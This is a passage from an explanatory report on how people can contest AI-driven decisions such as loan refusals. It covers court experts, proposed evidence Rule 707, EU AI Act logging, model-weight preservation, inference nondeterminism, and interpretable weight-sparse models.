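Joint work by the parties' experts narrowed the Trivago dispute considerably but did not settle which question mattered. A court-appointed expert can be more decisive. US federal courts may appoint one under Rule 706, though they seldom do. The parties can question that expert, but a judge without statistical training may find it hard to reject a neutral expert's opinion, even if it rests on a debatable choice like those in the Harvard case.

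A regulator is best placed to settle on a proxy when the missing evidence is confidential, as credit scores are. Auditors have an advantage in timing, but the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed how far a company can limit what outsiders examine.

These roles can be combined. The parties' experts could negotiate the seven points, and a neutral third party could hold the unseen cases and count the matches. The third party would not need an opinion on whether a tree or a linear formula is better. If the experts could not agree on a point, the judge would have to rule only on that point.

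### Secrecy, cost and unequal resources

Trade secrets don't have to prevent any of this. The Trivago experts testified in closed court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union lets a court or authority examine disputed secrets before deciding what to disclose. Arcidiacono's rebuttal was marked "attorneys' eyes only", which let lawyers and experts argue over data the public could not see. Cryptographic proofs could confirm which model ran without disclosing it, if the bank had committed to the model beforehand. But these arrangements help the applicant only if someone on her side can read the secret material.

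Seeing the final surrogate may not be enough, since an expert may have tried many and chosen the one that suited the client. A similar question has come up with experts who use chatbots. *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (Scarinci Hollenbeck, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered one side to hand over its expert's prompts because they were part of her method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In a separate Texas case, an expert for the manufacturer 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". By the magistrate judge's reasoning, an expert who presents a surrogate should also disclose the ones they discarded.

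Cost is a bigger obstacle for an individual than secrecy. EducationCounsel counted about 40 pages on the experts' statistics in the 130-page Harvard decision. An organisation can pay for an argument that long, but a person who wanted one loan can't. The bank can reuse its expert's analysis and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, note proposals for people to contest decisions through representatives or as a group. The bank could also pay for the neutral statistician, as long as it didn't choose the statistician alone.

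### Proposed Rule 707

In American courts, Rule 702 requires experts who rely on AI to show that their methods are reliable. The rules do less to stop non-experts from presenting a system's output. A bank employee might offer a printed chart of SHAP values as the reason for a refusal without knowing how the program works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

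The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Many commenters thought that term too broad. In May 2026, the committee decided to study a revised version instead of advancing the rule.

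As Furman describes it, the revised version covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Several of the factors the draft note lists for courts to consider would apply directly to a surrogate, including whether anyone has validated it in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. A fidelity of 94% over all applicants would be weak validation for a self-employed applicant, and even a higher figure would not prove faithfulness.

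The proposed rule is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. On 15 October, a panel of experts speaking to the committee struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). For example, a decision tree fitted to old loan decisions makes predictions, which could bring it within the draft's definition of AI, yet statisticians have brought similar models to court for decades. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

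Bellin instead proposes using hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee had thought the hearsay rule probably didn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system they used, its training methods and the prompts. In mid-November the proposal was awaiting the provincial attorney general's approval. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that existing rules cover AI-generated evidence.

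### Contesting a proxy by formal argument

Leofante and colleagues want systems that people can argue with, whereas the usual explanation methods give one answer and stop. In their design, the system can explain its outputs and correct itself, the challenger can produce grounds for an objection, and the two can exchange replies. They recommend building this with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others.

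One standard procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the arguments that are left. The dispute over the bank's income rule might go like this:

| Argument | What it attacks | Does the income explanation stand? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank: the model refused her because of her low income | Nothing | Yes |
| 2. The applicant: a rule about postal districts fits the records equally well | Argument 1 | No |
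| 3. The bank: a newly found record shows that the model refused a low earner in a seventh district | Argument 2 | Yes |
| 4. The applicant: a later version of the model made that decision | Argument 3 | No |

Both sides can see which claim the outcome now depends on, and the bank knows it has to answer the fourth argument. But the procedure cannot determine which version of the model made the decision. It also assumes that each attack succeeds, which the parties may also dispute. A person would still have to examine the evidence.

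The kind of explanation people receive limits the arguments they can make. In an example from Leofante and colleagues, a lender's rules treat any career break as an interruption of employment and refuse applicants without continuous employment. An attribution would show a mother that her career break counted against her, but if she had the rules, she could object that the lender penalises parental leave. If those rules came from a surrogate, however, the lender could reply that its model worked differently. Leofante and colleagues include surrogates among the explanations people could use, and stress that more faithful explanations will lead to better corrections. Theirs is a position paper, so it doesn't show how well the approach works in a real dispute.

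### When no proxy is acceptable

If no acceptable proxy can be found, one response is to stop using the system for decisions that people have a right to challenge. This is stricter than Rudin's proposal, which would allow an opaque model if no readable one were similarly accurate. The draft note to Rule 707 is similar in its treatment of evidence. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the system's reliability has not been shown, although validation studies could still show it.

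The argument for such a rule is that the bank chose the model and controls the records. If it loses nothing when every proxy fails, it has little reason to keep the data a successful proxy would need.

A party could block a useful system by refusing to agree to any proxy. The consequence should therefore depend on failing a test fixed in advance, and a neutral third party should set the test if the parties cannot. This would hold software to a standard that people don't have to meet. The courts did not make Harvard abandon its admissions committee when two economists disagreed about how it worked. One reason for the difference is that Harvard's officers could be questioned under oath, whereas a withdrawn scoring model can't be questioned or rerun.

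A ban is easier to justify for credit scoring than for finding tumours in scans. Accurate results can show that a tumour detector is useful even if nobody can explain how it works, but a refused borrower cannot learn from a low error rate whether the refusal was lawful. The bank could also replace its scoring model with a scorecard. It has no such substitute for the agent that reads customers' letters, so a more practical rule would let the bank keep using the agent but require an employee to decide disputed complaints afresh, without seeing the agent's conclusion.

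## Which design choices make later explanation easier?

Most of the bank's problems began when it replaced its scoring model without keeping a working copy. To explain its complaints agent, the bank would need more than a saved model, because the agent's behavior also depends on the files it opens and the replies it gets from other systems.

### Records of what happened

A good record lets someone rebuild the conditions of a decision. For the loan model, the bank needs the forty entries as the model received them, the score, the cut-off and the model's version. The ICO's *Task 3*, part of the British regulator's guidance on explaining AI, asks organisations to record every update to a model, what changed and how the change affects the outputs. The agent needs a longer list:

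| What to record | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Confirm that a rerun uses the model that handled the case |
| The operator's instructions | Separate a fault in the model from a fault in what the bank told it to do |
| Retrieved documents, as they read at the time | Show that the agent relied on a policy page that someone has since corrected |
| Every tool call and its result | Replay the run with the credit agency's original reply |
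| The random seed, which fixes the program's random choices | Repeat those choices |
| Who reviewed the case, and what they saw | Check whether a person really examined it |

Recorded tool results are not enough when an altered run makes a tool call that the original run did not. If the bank's agent sends the credit agency a new query, the record contains no response to it, and the investigator has to invent one.

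Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed this kind of recording for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Every robot would carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. An aircraft recorder is useful partly because accident investigators have a legal right to read it, so a robot's recorder would mainly help the manufacturer if no one else could open it.

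Records also have to be trustworthy. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its operator to account. They want the operator to demonstrate "procedural regularity", meaning that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. In the American visa lottery, for example, someone who loses could read the whole program and still not know whether officials reran it until they liked the winners. Kroll and colleagues recommend designing systems to produce this evidence from the start, using cryptographic commitments and random numbers that nobody can choose. The bank could similarly make a cryptographic commitment to its logs each day, which would expose later edits but not a false entry made at the time.

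The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The requirement has been postponed and now starts on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

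The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. As appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record. A bank might therefore try to comply by logging times, scores and errors but not the applicant's forty entries, and nobody could explain from that log why the bank refused her.

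Log retention is another weak point. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires suppliers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance page, gives the same minimum for organisations that use a system. The refused applicant asked for her explanation after a year, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months would have had none to show her. To justify deleting them, the lender would have to argue that six months suited a decision people can dispute for much longer.

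Even complete technical logs can omit the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was responsible or because nobody exercised oversight, and that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture these causes. If an employee approved 300 of the agent's closures in an hour, the bank needs a record of the employee's activity in that hour as well as of the agent's forty steps.

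### Keeping the model

A model's weights take little space to store, and they can settle later questions about how the model behaved. A scoring model made of a few hundred trees usually fits in a file smaller than a short video. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. The bank must also keep the software that ran the model and the code that turned an application form into the model's inputs, since the weights are useless without them.

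If the bank rents its language model, only the supplier can preserve it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' own possible interests, but not explaining old decisions to the people they affected. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi relays the criticism that the promise ends with the company and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for somebody else to take over the weights.

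A developer can also preserve a model without letting people use it. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do this for every model. A bank with a disputed letter from 2025 might find that the model still exists but nobody will run it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem with OpenAI's deactivated research model.

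### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm shows what outsiders can do when they have the model itself. From 2017 the Dutch city used the algorithm to rank tens of thousands of welfare recipients by their risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. It paused the system in 2021. According to a report by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, external auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results.

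Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of such a system. It made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam provided the model file, after a year of negotiation (The Markup, *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms*, 2023). Officials sent the training data by accident, in the source code of some charts.

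The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, according to *Rotterdam risk scores*, an artist-programmer's page about the system. The reporters would have learned little by reading it from start to finish. They rebuilt the system and tested how it scored people. Being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score. Ethnicity was not among the inputs, but language skills can stand in for it, and the reporters concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

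Researchers who studied COMPAS had to infer its formula from scores and incomplete inputs, and they still disagree about the role of race. In Rotterdam, reporters could run the model itself, so nobody had to fit a surrogate or argue about its fidelity. They also had the training data, which let them test the model on realistic people instead of guessing which combinations of its 315 inputs occur in real life. The model file doesn't record what happened after the scoring, such as how officials treated the people the model flagged. The city could have run the reporters' tests at any time since 2017, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

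### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A scoring model like Rotterdam's always gives the same score for the same data, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, even with the same weights. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the answer should always be the same.

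It often isn't, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition affects the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

When a program adds 0.1 to a huge number, rounding can erase the 0.1, so the order of calculation can change the result. A server usually handles several users' requests together in a batch and picks the fastest order for a batch of that size. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of the model's probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

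Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

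The fix is to make the program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the program ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Later systems give very different figures for the cost:

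- *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request for repeatable output to ten ordinary ones cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, because all eleven had to use the slower method. Its own system checks and, if necessary, redoes the output of the requests that need to be repeatable.
- *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch by padding it, and processed 15% to 324% more than the method that fixes the order for every batch size.
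- *EigenAI* (2026) reports that repeatability added only about 1.8% to the waiting time on its own system.

The figures suggest that the price of these designs has been falling, but they don't show what a bank's supplier would pay, because each team measured its own design on its own machines.

Software with a repeatable mode may also fail to give repeatable output. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch, the way the program divided up a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Three of the four configurations gave identical numbers throughout with a Llama model, but all four showed differences in every type of test with a Gemma model. Such differences could change the answer, though they don't always. Qin and colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a computer-checked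 proof, but it runs on a single graphics processor and was slower than the standard modes. Its guarantee holds only for a fixed model, software and hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the type or number of graphics processors can also change answers. An operator that wants exact replays years later therefore has to record its hardware and software, and perhaps keep some of the old machines.

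Repeatability helps with explanation in two ways. An examiner who holds the weights can rerun a recorded case and confirm that this model produced that answer. Without repeatability, the operator could blame any mismatch on rounding. The examiner can also change one sentence in the applicant's letter and know that a different result comes from that change. She should still test many variations, because if "complaint" and "enquiry" were almost tied for this letter, deleting a comma might change the answer, and the comma would be a poor explanation.

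### Choosing a system that is easier to read or copy

For decisions based on social or demographic data, the ICO tells organisations to prioritise readable models and avoid opaque ones. It accepts opaque models for tasks such as recognising speech or images, where readable ones may not be feasible. It also describes how some banks and insurers use an opaque "challenger" model to help find useful inputs, but a readable model to make decisions about customers. For example, if the challenger shows that debt matters more for people with short job histories, the bank could add that combination to its scorecard. The ICO wants the bank to document what every such combined input means.

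A less drastic option is to restrict an opaque model with rules that anyone can state. The bank could require that more missed payments never lower the estimated risk, or that a small change in income changes the score only slightly. Günther and colleagues showed that the second kind of guarantee lets people use a counterfactual to draw conclusions about cases near the one it describes. These restrictions make the model less accurate if the true pattern breaks them.

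Developers can also train a network so that a small decision tree will be able to copy it. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018) do this in *Beyond Sparsity* by adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y_i$ is the true outcome for case $i$, such as whether the borrower repaid, and $\ell$ measures the error of the network's prediction. To find $\Omega$, the program fits a tree to the network's predictions and calculates the average number of questions needed per case. Suppose one network has an average error of 0.30 and its tree needs nine questions per case, while another has an average error of 0.32 and its tree needs four. Using these average errors and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, the totals are 0.39 and 0.36, so training favours the second network, although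 it is slightly less accurate.

Training lowers the total loss through small adjustments to the weights, but each adjustment may leave the tree unchanged or suddenly rearrange it. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate the number of questions in the tree from the weights, which gives a smooth quantity to reduce. On tasks that included the treatment of sepsis and HIV, they report networks that people could follow more easily than those trained with standard penalties, without a loss of predictive power.

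That is encouraging for medical records of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee the same for loans. The penalty also depends on the tree's length, not its fidelity to the network, so the bank would still have to test fidelity on held-out cases, including self-employed applicants. If their finances follow different rules, a network penalized for complexity may fail to learn those rules and make worse decisions, even if the tree explains the network accurately.

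### Language models with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made small language models easier to interpret by forcing most of their weights to be zero. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each artificial neuron had only a few connections to trace.

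The researchers then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. In the sparse models these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another detected whether it was single or double, and an attention mechanism carried that information to the end of the text.

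A circuit for closing lists of numbers gave a better test of the explanation. The model had to write either one closing bracket or two, and the circuit seemed to determine which by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. With invented numbers, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, which might exceed a threshold of 0.15 and produce two closing brackets. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

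Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. Explaining each of three circuits took a researcher roughly a day, even though the tasks were far simpler than reading a complaint.

They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate between the models' internal values at every stage. Like Ameisen and colleagues' replacement models, the sparse model has to match intermediate steps as well as answers. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to resemble its signal for single ones, and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task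 had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. To save computation, they suggest bridging models only on narrow, important subjects such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.

Later work has found that a readable circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, then ran the search on a nonsense task that required continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule.

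Another of its tests resembles the bank's problem with income and postal districts. In the sentences used for the search, a man and a woman always appeared together, and the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first name. A circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. Many of the 77 successful searches found only the second rule, which fails when both people have the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in same-sex sentences. The post attributes the problem to the search method, not sparse training, and notes that a different way of switching off the unused parts might have produced more faithful circuits.

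Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead. They removed a weight, had a language model describe the text on which the removal made a difference, and tested the description on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still lacked a reliable short description.

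*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that deleting weights from a trained image classifier did not make its computation simpler. The circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did. Although deleting weights after training would take much less compute, developers probably have to choose sparsity before training, which rules it out for systems already in use.

### What stands in the way, and who benefits

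Records kept to explain decisions also contain personal data. The bank's logs would contain incomes, debts and angry letters, and data protection law limits how long it can keep them. Rotterdam's accidental release let reporters test the model properly, but it also disclosed data about welfare recipients that the city had not meant to share. The bank could reduce the risk by storing names separately and keeping full records only until the deadline for a legal challenge.

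Stored weights can be stolen, and systems that are easier to understand are also easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues used their account of the bracket circuit to write text that fooled the model. Someone who knows the bank's scorecard could exaggerate the answers that earn the most points, so the bank would have to verify those answers. Suppliers may also refuse to release weights or instructions because competitors could copy them.

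Storage is rarely the obstacle. The bank's 60,000 applications take 60 megabytes at a kilobyte each. An agent's run of a million tokens takes about four megabytes of text, so a million runs would need four terabytes, which a bank can easily afford. Running old models and producing repeatable outputs cost more, and the operator pays for them long before it knows whether anyone will dispute a decision.

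It also matters who can use the result:

| Choice | What the operator or developer gains | What the applicant's expert still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed logs | Can trace a fault quickly | Access, and evidence that nobody altered them |
| Kept weights | Can rerun old cases | A copy, or someone who will run her tests |
| Repeatable outputs | Can isolate the effect of one change | The model and a matching computer system |
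| Training for a small tree | Gets a surrogate that is easier to read | Query access or past decisions to check the tree |
| Weight-sparse training | Can study internal steps | The weights and considerable expertise |
| A published scorecard | Can explain any decision by adding up points | The applicant's data, and proof that the bank used the scorecard |

The published scorecard requires the least from an outsider. For opaque systems, having an independent party hold a copy would help most, because an expert could submit tests without seeing the weights and the bank could not withdraw the model. The bank could have arranged this when it bought the old scoring model by contractually requiring the supplier to deposit each version and keep it runnable for as long as a customer could bring a claim.
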